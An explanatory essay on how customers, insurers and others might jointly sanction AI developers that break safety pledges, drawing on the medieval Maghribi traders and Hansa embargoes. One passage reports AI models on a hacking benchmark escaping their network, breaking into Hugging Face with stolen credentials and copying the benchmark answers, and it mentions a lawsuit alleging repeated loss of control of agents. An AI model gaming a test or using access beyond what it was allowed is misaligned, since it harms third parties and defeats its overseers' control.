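# Who could carry out coordinated sanctions against AI developers that break safety pledges

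## What counts as breaking an AI safety pledge, and what would a sanction be?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test their models, protect them against theft and misuse, report what they find and, in some cases, stop work when a model becomes too dangerous. Most of these safety pledges are voluntary, and a developer that breaks one usually faces no legal penalty. But it depends on customers, suppliers of chips and data centres, insurers, investors and researchers. In principle, these groups could refuse to deal with a developer that had broken a pledge, much as the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century reportedly refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. To do so, these groups would first need to agree on what the developer had promised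 and what counts as breaking that promise.

### The pledges

A developer's main pledge is normally its safety framework, a document that names the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google the Frontier Safety Framework and xAI the Risk Management Framework. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the frameworks differ in rigour but share a structure, in which the company sets levels of risk and ties particular safeguards to each. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its highest level, "Critical", until adequate safeguards exist. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated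 a framework in 2025.

Developers have also made joint commitments to governments. Seven companies agreed to a list of eight commitments with the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of flaws
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
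- protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people to identify AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot safely do
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would keep to the list until regulation covering the same issues took effect. Then, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, which turned each company's internal policy into a promise to others.

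There was a reasonable case for keeping safety commitments voluntary, since the companies understood their systems better than anyone and conventional regulation was too slow to keep up. But according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, voluntary measures carry no penalties and often nobody monitors them. A company can sign and then do little, or do something that no outsider can verify. The White House set up no process for checking whether companies kept the commitments they made to it.

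Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed the White House, Seoul and company pledges together against a standard definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost found that the pledges met none of the three. These are one analyst's ratings, but it is hard to dispute that the pledges by themselves give no body the power to impose consequences. A few laws have begun to change this. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that sum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

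### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies had kept their pledges. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. As evidence, they used what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

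The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The average for third-party reporting, the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws, was only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero on it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to punish breaches from outside, since independent researchers are one of the few ways that outsiders learn of a problem. The average for protecting model weights was even lower, though Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits their other numbers, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, which caps the average at about 21%.

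The study measures how much companies disclose, so a low score does not show that a company broke a promise. The signatories promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. High scores can also mislead. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, several of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A customer or insurer deciding whether to drop a developer would need evidence of a particular promise and of particular conduct that contradicts it.

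### Breaking a pledge in force

A breach here means conduct that contradicts a pledge still in force. The best documented allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating a launch as "High" capability in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog for which Gallagher writes, argued that this classification obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment before launch. Such safeguards are meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

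OpenAI denied any breach. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed.

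The critics seem to have the stronger argument, if only because OpenAI clarified its rule in the report it published with the model. But nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release, and a customer who wanted to act on it would have had to take a side in a dispute over the rule's wording.

A later allegation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet California's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. By mid-September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in any of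 their safety reports. OpenAI said it was confident that it was complying with the law and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had tested the models, remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but anyone can confirm that the published reports omit them.

Even a numerical limit can be disputed. In August 2025 xAI pledged not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher.

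### Rewriting a pledge

A developer can also change its pledge. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

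Dropping a commitment can look a lot like breaking it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, expected the change to upset some people and defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. He also wrote that the old rule had created enormous pressure within the company to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have forced a slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

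By the definition used here, Karnofsky is right and the revision was not a breach, because Anthropic changed its rule publicly, on a stated date, under a power it had reserved. The change still removed what many people had valued in the policy. If only breaches are punished, a developer that expects to miss a commitment can avoid sanctions by rewriting it first. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July of that year, so outsiders also have to check which text applied on a given day. But if every revision were punished, the companies that had promised most would have the most to lose, and a developer's safest course would be to promise very little.

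### Accidents

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the benchmark. Using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, they broke into its production systems and copied the answers from its database.

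Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI later reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. It paused training and deactivated the prototype.

Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, and harm alone does not show that a developer broke a pledge, but its conduct around an accident may. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the prototype looked as if it had met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the point at which the company had pledged to halt development. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?* that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied this at the end of July. If the prototype met the threshold, the pause in training could count as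 OpenAI keeping its pledge.

California has since taken a harsher view. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team discovered the activity internally, but the state says that, on OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face days later. An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court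 has yet tested the state's allegations. If the state proves them, the breach will be OpenAI's failure to keep its promises about monitoring and containment, and the attack will be the evidence for it.

### Sanctions and coalitions

A sanction means withholding something the developer needs (money, computing power, insurance cover, permission or labour) because it broke a pledge. A bank that switches to a cheaper model costs its old supplier money but doesn't sanction it, since the supplier learns nothing about the consequences of breaking a pledge.

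Bad publicity is not a sanction either. The Midas Project publishes a running record of alleged violations, and journalists have covered several of them in detail. OpenAI drew such coverage in February 2026 and released major models in July and September. Customers and investors can learn of an alleged violation through publicity, but the developer loses nothing it needs until one of them refuses to do business with it.

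A sanctioning coalition is a group whose members would each withhold business from a developer that broke a pledge, even if the developer had not harmed them. Victims alone are often too few to matter, and they may have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the developer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration after the July attack. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders. If the victim keeps working with the developer, any punishment has to come from businesses the developer did not harm.

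Several groups have something to withhold:

| Group | What it could withhold |
|---|---|
| Business customers | Spending on models and services |
| Cloud, chip and app-store companies | Computing power, hardware, access to users |
| Insurers | Cover against losses and lawsuits |
| Governments | Contracts, permission to release or operate |
| Researchers | Their labour |
| Rival developers | Shared information and joint projects |
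| Investors | Capital |

Those with leverage over a developer may not want to use it for safety. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They expected the pressure to do so to come from investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for billion-dollar training runs and would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

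## Why did Maghribi merchants shun agents who had cheated someone else?

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and north Africa west of Egypt) who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, who wanted to sell flax in Palermo could make the slow, dangerous voyage with it or send it to an agent there. The agent would unload the ship, store the goods, pay the customs duties and bribes, and decide when, to whom and at what price to sell.

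Sending the flax to an agent was also risky. The agent could sell it, report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant would struggle to prove it. Economists call this an agency problem. The merchant would hire an agent only if he had some reason to believe that the agent would still find honesty worthwhile once he held the goods. Otherwise, both would lose the business.

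Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribis solved the problem of cheating by agents by forming a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated any of them. This is called multilateral punishment, because everyone in the group punishes the cheat, not only the party that lost money. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), by the Cambridge economists Edwards and Ogilvie, disputes nearly all of Greif's account, but notes that the World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with it.

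According to Greif, each merchant avoided known cheats because it was in his own interest, given what he expected other merchants to do. This made the punishment self-enforcing, so even merchants who had lost nothing joined in. A known cheat might be the best-placed agent in Palermo, and if other merchants had kept hiring him, the threat of exclusion would have been empty.

### The letters in the geniza

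Almost everything known about the Maghribis comes from the Cairo geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. Jews left writings there that might contain the name of God, along with many business letters, accounts and court records. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about eleventh-century traders. Another geniza scholar, S. D. Goitein, estimated that Maghribis wrote about 90% of the business letters from that century.

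Greif's main example is Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem. In 1055 Abun wrote a bitter letter to Hayyim ben Ammar, a merchant in Alexandria whose family lived in Palermo. Hayyim was ashamed to receive Abun's letters, and Naharay ben Nissim, a leading trader in Fustat, had stopped answering them. Abun complained that if anyone so much as said "5 times 5", someone would reply that Abun had stolen money from "the Maghribi gentleman". In another letter he wrote that nobody in the area would go into business with him. Greif concluded that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun until he compensated the man he had wronged.

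Maymun ben Khalfa's letter to Naharay, written from Palermo in about 1050, is more direct evidence about the merchants who had lost nothing. Naharay had fallen out with an agent in Palermo. Maymun believed that the agent had behaved properly, and told Naharay that the dispute "worries all of us". On Greif's reading, Maymun was worried because an open accusation would have obliged him to punish the agent too, and he would have lost a useful associate over someone else's dispute.

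Other letters show how a bad reputation could hurt a trader. Samhun ben Da'ud, in Tunisia, complained that abusive letters from his creditors had reached everyone and disgraced him. Around 1040, after accusations against another Tunisian trader, Yahya ben Musa, people who owed his family money withheld it. According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), about 15% of the letters' content discusses other traders' behaviour, the largest category after reports of transactions.

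### Greif's model

Greif used game theory to show how shunning could be profitable. *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006) restates his model in a slightly simpler form, which this section follows. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate how the model works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| M | Number of merchants | 100 |
| A | Number of agents | 150 |
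| δ | What income next period is worth today, as a share of its face value | 0.9 |
| τ | Chance that a merchant and agent have to part for reasons unrelated to conduct | 0.5 |
| α | What an agent gains by cheating once | 20 |
| w̄ | What an agent earns in a period without an employer | 1 |
| h | Chance that an agent looking for work finds it in a given period | 0.5 if honest, 0 if shunned |

In each period a merchant employs one agent and offers him a wage, W. The agent either does the job and collects W, or cheats and collects α. The merchant then decides whether to keep him. With probability τ, a merchant has to let his agent go even if he is satisfied with him, perhaps because the merchant is bankrupt or his trade has moved to another port. Merchants without an agent then choose among the agents looking for work.

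Let V be the value to an honest agent of having a job, counting all his future income, and U the value of looking for one. Then:

V = W + δ[(1 − τ)V + τU]

U = hV + (1 − h)(w̄ + δU)

The first equation adds this period's wage to the discounted value of next period, when the agent either still has the job or is looking for another. In the second equation, an agent looking for work finds it immediately with probability h. Otherwise he receives w̄ and tries again next period.

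An agent whom everyone shuns earns w̄ in every period for ever. Call the value of that life S, which equals w̄/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in α now and S from the next period on, so an agent stays honest if:

V ≥ α + δS

This determines the lowest wage that will keep an agent honest, which is always more than he could earn without an employer. Patient agents (high δ) will stay honest for less, as will agents who can expect to find new work quickly if they keep a clean record (high h). Merchants have to pay more when jobs are likely to end even if the agent is honest (high τ), when there is more to steal (high α), when agents can earn more without an employer (high w̄), or when cheats can easily find new employers.

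The model's central result is that if other merchants shun cheats, every merchant strictly prefers to hire an agent with a clean record, because a known cheat costs more to keep honest. Whether or not an agent has cheated before, his employer must bring the value of his job up to α + δS to keep him honest. An agent with a clean record gets part of that value from his prospects after a forced separation, because other merchants will hire him. A known cheat has no such prospects, so his employer must make up the difference, exactly δτ(U − S), in wages.

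Greif also compared this arrangement with bilateral punishment, in which only the victim dismisses the cheat. Collective punishment lowers the wage merchants have to pay and can make trade possible where bilateral punishment can't.

### The three wages

In the illustration, half of the 100 merchants lose their agents each period, so 50 are hiring. Fifty agents still have jobs and the other 100 are looking for work, so an honest agent who is looking has an even chance of being hired. A shunned agent's future is worth S = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent will therefore stay honest only if his job is worth at least 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29.

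If a job is worth 29 to an honest agent, looking for work is worth about 27.3 to him. His prospects from the next period on are then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 27.3), or about 25.3, so a wage of about 3.7 brings the job's value to 29.

If a shunned cheat finds a job, his prospects when it ends are worth 10. His prospects when he takes the job are therefore worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 10) = 17.55, and he needs a wage of 11.45 to bring the total to 29.

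Now suppose that merchants hire known cheats as readily as anyone else. A cheat loses his current job but has an even chance of finding another straight away, so he gives up very little by cheating. The value of looking for work, U, replaces S in the condition for honesty. Solving the equations again gives U = 105 and V = 114.5, and the wage that keeps any agent honest rises to about 15.7.

| What merchants do | Agent | Wage needed to keep him honest |
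|---|---|---|
| Shun cheats | Clean record | About 3.7 |
| Shun cheats | Known cheat | About 11.5 |
| Hire cheats as readily as others | Any | About 15.7 |

In the model, a merchant who hired a known cheat at the ordinary wage of 3.7 would lose his goods. An agent nobody else will hire gains about 14.9 from working honestly at that wage and 29 from stealing again. The merchant could keep him honest by paying 11.5, but other agents will work honestly for a third of that. So he turns the cheat away, even if he feels no loyalty to the victim and nobody would punish him for hiring the cheat. He doesn't need to believe the cheat is more dishonest than other agents either, because the model assumes all agents are equally inclined to steal.

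Shunning can also determine whether merchants hire agents at all. Suppose a merchant makes 25 a period before wages if he employs an honest agent, and 10 if he works alone. He will pay an agent up to 15, so he will hire one at the wage of 3.7 that is enough with shunning, but not at the 15.7 needed without it.

The shunning depends on merchants expecting one another to shun cheats. If each expects the others to overlook cheating, a cheat's prospects are as good as anyone's. He then costs no more to employ than an honest agent, and a merchant he hasn't cheated has no reason to refuse him. Greif calls the expectation that others will shun cheats collectivist and the expectation that they will overlook cheating individualistic. Either can sustain itself, as can an equilibrium in which nobody hires an agent.

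### What the model assumes

Merchants can be choosy because there are more agents than merchants. The market for frontier AI models is roughly the reverse, with a few developers serving many customers. If so many agents had cheated that there weren't enough honest ones, some merchants would have to hire a cheat or go without an agent, and the punishment would break down.

The result also depends on some jobs ending for reasons unrelated to cheating. If none did, τ would be zero, and an agent's prospects with other merchants would not affect his conduct in his current job. In the illustration, honest agents and cheats would both work for 2.9, and merchants who shunned cheats would do so only because they were indifferent between the two.

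It is harder to defend the two further assumptions that replacing an agent costs the merchant nothing and that everyone can see what every agent does. Agents are also assumed to live forever, because otherwise an agent near the end of his career would have little to lose by cheating. Greif answered this last problem by arguing that sons inherited their fathers' place in the coalition, so an old man's cheating would hurt his children.

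### Did the coalition exist?

Edwards and Ogilvie argued that there was no coalition. In their account, the Maghribis enforced contracts as other merchants did, through courts, repeated dealings and some gossip. They went back to the translated letters and disputed each of Greif's five main examples.

Greif's critics began with the courts. According to Gil, most Maghribi business associations were based on deeds drawn up by courts. Traders sued one another before Jewish judges and took some disputes to Muslim ones, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to collect a debt. But registering a partnership or recovering a debt is easier than proving that an agent a thousand miles away lied about a price. In his first rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif objected that the critics' examples came mainly from the compulsory procedures for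 settling dead traders' estates. He later found that the secondary works they cited contained only four court cases about agents, all in Jewish courts.

The critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, softened their claim about the legal system. In 2008 they called it the main way in which the Maghribis enforced contracts. By the final version they held that the evidence was too thin to show how much the legal system had mattered for agents, and that traders used it as a last resort. *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, a chronology on Greif's website, documents these changes with quotations.

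Edwards and Ogilvie found Maghribis in partnership with Muslims, and one large merchant of the 1020s and 1030s who employed many Muslim agents. A coalition that could punish only its own members can't explain why Maghribis trusted these outsiders. Greif went through the references and found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners and at least 550 Maghribi ones, which puts the Muslim share below 2%. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, by comparison, at least 18% of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents went with non-Genoese agents. Greif expected a few exceptions, because a merchant might accept an outsider's greater temptation to cheat if the deal was good enough. The Maghribis clearly preferred their own people, but that preference could have causes other than the coalition's power to punish its members.

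News was slow and often wrong. Edwards and Ogilvie describe two brothers in Algeria who wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after his death. Traders regularly complained of false rumours. One trader, Khalluf ben Musa, told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him "had I listened to what people say". Khalluf had heard the gossip and ignored it, which is a problem for Greif's account. But Greif's reply about the speed of news is reasonable. Merchants didn't all need to hear of every theft when it happened, as long as each could ask about an agent before hiring him and had a reason to.

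The dispute over Abun's letter was the most detailed. Edwards and Ogilvie noted that the accusation had come up in a "court" and that Abun also wrote of money he supposedly owed the authorities. They added that Naharay was the only man Abun named as having stopped writing. Hayyim was in Alexandria, 315 miles from Jerusalem, and none of Abun's surviving letters mentions any compensation. Within four years Abun was doing business with Naharay again.

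Greif answered that the word translated as "court" was *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, and that Abun only feared trouble with the authorities. He also argued that Hayyim would surely have told his relatives in Sicily. His defence of the case doesn't return to the compensation. According to that defence, the money apparently belonged to the estate of Hayyim's father, a Sicilian trader who had died in Jerusalem. If so, Hayyim was an heir of the victim, which weakens Greif's argument because Hayyim's coldness towards Abun isn't evidence of how bystanders behaved. The remaining evidence is Naharay's silence, the talk in Jerusalem and Abun's complaint that nobody would work with him. It shows that Abun's reputation had suffered badly among people he hadn't robbed, but not that the whole community shut him out.

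Edwards and Ogilvie thought the agent in Maymun's letter was the merchants' official representative in Palermo, so any accusation against him would have worried them all. Greif replied that the original text calls the agent a respected elder. He also asked why merchants who thought the man honest would worry, when they could have kept using him. His explanation is that an agent whom others consider a cheat has less to lose, and so becomes a risk even to those who believe in him. This reasoning matches the model's, but one sentence of a letter is weak evidence for it.

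Yahya's case suggests that courts and reputation worked together. His neighbours began to withhold money when a power of attorney against him arrived from Egypt, and a judge's intervention calmed them. Edwards and Ogilvie saw this as the legal system at work. Greif pointed out that Yahya's opponent had already appealed to the court several times without success, and was now threatening to denounce Yahya to Jewish communities "in east and west". Both readings can be true, since traders learned from the power of attorney that there was a serious claim and then applied the pressure themselves.

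By the end the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. The final version of the critics' article, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), still held that no example proved a coalition existed, but it accepted that some of the traders formed "a web of trusted business associates" which helped to enforce contracts, though this web was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded. Greif retorted that this was his own view under another name. That is not quite right, because in 1989 he had described a coalition in which all the merchants agreed never to employ a cheat. In 2012 he left open whether the group included all the Maghribis or only some of them. The letters support the looser claim that cheating one merchant could lose an agent business with others, but nobody has produced a letter that shows the whole group refusing to hire someone.

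### When merchants can't be sure who cheated

Harbord accepted that the Maghribis punished cheats collectively, but found that Greif's model explains only why other merchants would refuse to hire a known cheat, not why the victim would dismiss him in the first place.

Suppose only the victim knows about the theft. If he says nothing, the agent's reputation is unharmed, and the usual pay of 3.7 should be enough to keep the agent honest from then on. A replacement would cost the same 3.7, plus the trouble of finding one, so the victim does better to keep the thief, however small that trouble is. Agents can work this out too, so they all cheat, and merchants stop hiring them.

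The problem disappears if everyone can see the theft. Other merchants will then shun the agent, he will need a wage of 11.5 to stay honest, and his employer will replace him as long as finding a new agent costs less than the extra wages. But the letters suggest that merchants often couldn't see what other people's agents did. One trader confided that a consignment in his care belonged to another merchant and added that "no one knows this except myself". The threat to denounce Yahya would also have been pointless if everyone had already known what he did.

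Harbord solved this by adding a practice that Greif had described but left out of the model, in which an agent who cheated could clear his name by paying the merchant he had wronged. In the illustration, an agent who steals 20 must hand back about 16.3 at once. That leaves him with 3.7, the same as he would have earned by honest work, so he gains nothing by stealing. If he refuses, the merchant dismisses him, everyone shuns him, and he must pay about 17.3 to be employable again, which he will do because a clean record is worth that much to him. The merchant therefore has a good reason to dismiss an agent who won't pay, because dismissal is how the merchant gets his money.

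Some letters fit this account. One trader settled a dispute with an agent for 100 dinars and asked his correspondent to take note, presumably so that others would know they could deal with the agent again.

Compensation, however, lets a merchant make money by accusing an honest agent. To deter this, Harbord drew on another Maghribi custom, which let traders cheat a cheater without being punished. In Harbord's version, a merchant caught making a false accusation is cheated out of one period's trade. If an honest agent brings in 25 a period, as before, false accusations stop being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches about 46%. Agents could raise that chance by doing important business in front of witnesses and naming them in their reports.

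The payment matters most when honest agents can look guilty. Ships sank and pirates took cargoes, and a merchant in Fustat couldn't always tell a real loss from an invented one. If he excused every unexplained loss, his agents would invent more, but if merchants shunned every agent who reported one, they would lose honest men. Suppose that, in the illustration, one cargo in ten disappears without proof. The merchants would ban ten agents each period, and after six periods fewer than 100 of the original 150 would be left to serve 100 merchants. With no newcomers to replace them, collective punishment would collapse. Well before that, agents would demand higher wages to compensate for the risk of undeserved exclusion, and under Harbord's assumptions merchants would respond by shipping less.

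Agents who pay compensation can stay in the trade. An honest agent who loses a cargo to a storm still has to pay, which is unfair, but he can work again. In Harbord's model, merchants ship more under this rule than under permanent exclusion, as long as the temptation to steal grows faster with cargo size than the profit from trading does. The model assumes that agents can afford to pay.

Harbord also questioned whether wages kept agents honest. Goitein found that records of wages or commissions for agents were "next to nonexistent". Traders usually served each other through partnerships or what historians call formal friendships, in which each handled the other's goods without pay. Greif himself found that 71% of Maghribi traders acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21% in Genoa.

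In Harbord's model of a formal friendship, a trader who cheats loses both the agents who sell his goods and his own work as an agent. That loss can be enough to keep him honest without any wage, and it is enough with the illustrative numbers. Exclusion also becomes easier to sustain, because anyone may cheat a known cheat without being punished. A known cheat expects his partners to cheat him and so cheats them first, which means honest traders do better to deal with one another. The victim has the same reason to break off the friendship, as long as a new partner isn't too hard to find. But a trader who lost a friend's cargo at sea could still look like a thief, so Harbord kept the compensation payment in this model too.

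## What keeps a boycott together when taking part is costly?

In Greif's model, a merchant lost nothing by refusing to hire a cheat, and he protected his goods. A business that buys frontier AI models, by contrast, can choose among only a handful of developers, and leaving one may mean using a weaker model, rewriting software and repeating its own tests. If two or three developers have broken pledges, it may have almost no suppliers left. Leaving may not protect the business either. A bank whose supplier skipped a test for loss of control can probably expect the same service as before, perhaps at a better price if other customers are leaving. All this is an inference from the assumptions of Greif's model, and it would fail if models became so alike that a customer could switch in an afternoon.

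Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 equal customers and that leaving would cost each of them $2 million. If 500 leave, the developer gives in and its rivals take note, which is worth $10 million to every customer, including those that stayed. One customer reckons there is a 1% chance that its own departure will decide the outcome. Leaving is then worth $100,000 to it and costs $2 million, so it stays. The other 999 reason the same way, although each would have been $8 million better off if they had all left. This is free riding. In symbols, a customer leaves only if:

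pd + L ≥ k

Here k is the cost of leaving, d is what a successful sanction is worth to the customer, p is the chance that the customer's own departure decides whether the sanction succeeds, and L is what the customer would lose by staying. In the example, L is zero. To hold a costly boycott together, somebody has to raise p or L, or lower k.

### How a ruler could buy off traders

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem when they boycotted rulers. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on Maghribi merchants' goods from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the increase. That tariff had affected all of them, whereas a ruler who robbed only a few merchants was harder to punish, because the rest could still trade profitably at his port.

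Greif, Milgrom and Weingast modelled this problem in 1994, and Greif restated their argument in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Suppose x merchants visit a city each year and their trade is worth f(x). Trade grows with the number of merchants up to a peak, where one more merchant adds nothing. For each unit of trade, the city takes a toll of t and spends c on protection, so it earns (t − c)f(x) a year. If it cheats some merchants by withdrawing their protection, it saves money that year and they lose their goods.

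When trade is at its peak, the city can always profit by cheating a few merchants. The last merchants to arrive add almost nothing to trade, so the city loses almost nothing if they never come back. This remains true even if each victim persuades several friends to leave with him.

The calculation changes if a guild, an association of merchants, announces an embargo and everyone obeys. The city then loses its average profit per merchant, which is much larger than its profit on the last one. It will protect all of them if:

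c ≤ γ(t − c)

where γ is the value today of receiving 1 every year from next year on. If next year's income is worth 0.9 of its face value, γ is 9.

An embargo is hard to maintain because it makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the city. A city with an empty port has good reason to treat the next merchant well, so he can believe its promises and may get unusually good terms. The city can keep persuading merchants to break the embargo this way until trade has recovered so far that it would gain by cheating the next one.

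An invented example shows how much participation matters. Suppose a city's trade is worth 100(2x − x²), where x is the share of the usual merchants who come, and the city collects a 12% toll and spends 9% of the trade's value on protection. At full trade it earns 3 a year. If it cheats a fifth of the merchants, it saves 1.8 at once. If only the victims leave, trade falls by just 4%, and the lost profit is worth about 1.1 today, less than the city saved. An embargo that the guild can't enforce may be no better a deterrent, because the city can win back the four-fifths it hasn't cheated. If every merchant stays away for good, the city loses future profit worth 27 today.

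AI customers are more like these merchants than like the Maghribis who hired agents, because a developer that has lost half its customers has a strong reason to offer the rest a discount.

### The embargoes of Bruges

German merchants in Bruges gained little from an embargo they could not enforce. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most other foreign traders moved their business to nearby Aardenburg. Two years later Bruges signed a new agreement and they returned. The city then respected the other foreigners' rights but ignored its promises to the Germans. Greif explains that the Germans' trading office, or Kontor, represented only the merchants who were in Bruges at the time, so it had no authority over other Germans who might arrive during an embargo.

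The German towns acquired that hold in 1284, when they embargoed Norway for the pillaging of a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every German Kontor. The Germans embargoed Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, without the other foreigners, and this time the city kept its agreement.

Relations broke down again around 1350, mainly because Bruges would not compensate the Germans for losses in the war between England and France. In 1358 the Hansa, the league of German towns, announced an embargo and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering trading privileges to Kampen, a town outside the league that accepted, and to Cologne, a member that refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360, so the embargo evidently survived some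 trade by outsiders.

Expulsion was a serious threat because membership was valuable. A local guild usually controlled retail trade in its own town and exempted its members from tolls. A merchant who broke an embargo could lose these benefits, which therefore worked as a bond for his good behaviour and made L large in the notation used for AI customers.

Greif's case rests on a small number of embargoes, and Bruges may have had other reasons to behave better after 1309. Von der Fehr and Harbord also disputed the theory in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011). In their version of the model, guilds needed the power to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members who broke embargoes. AI customers would struggle to meet even that condition, because they can't stop a newcomer from buying a model.

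### Members who won't punish

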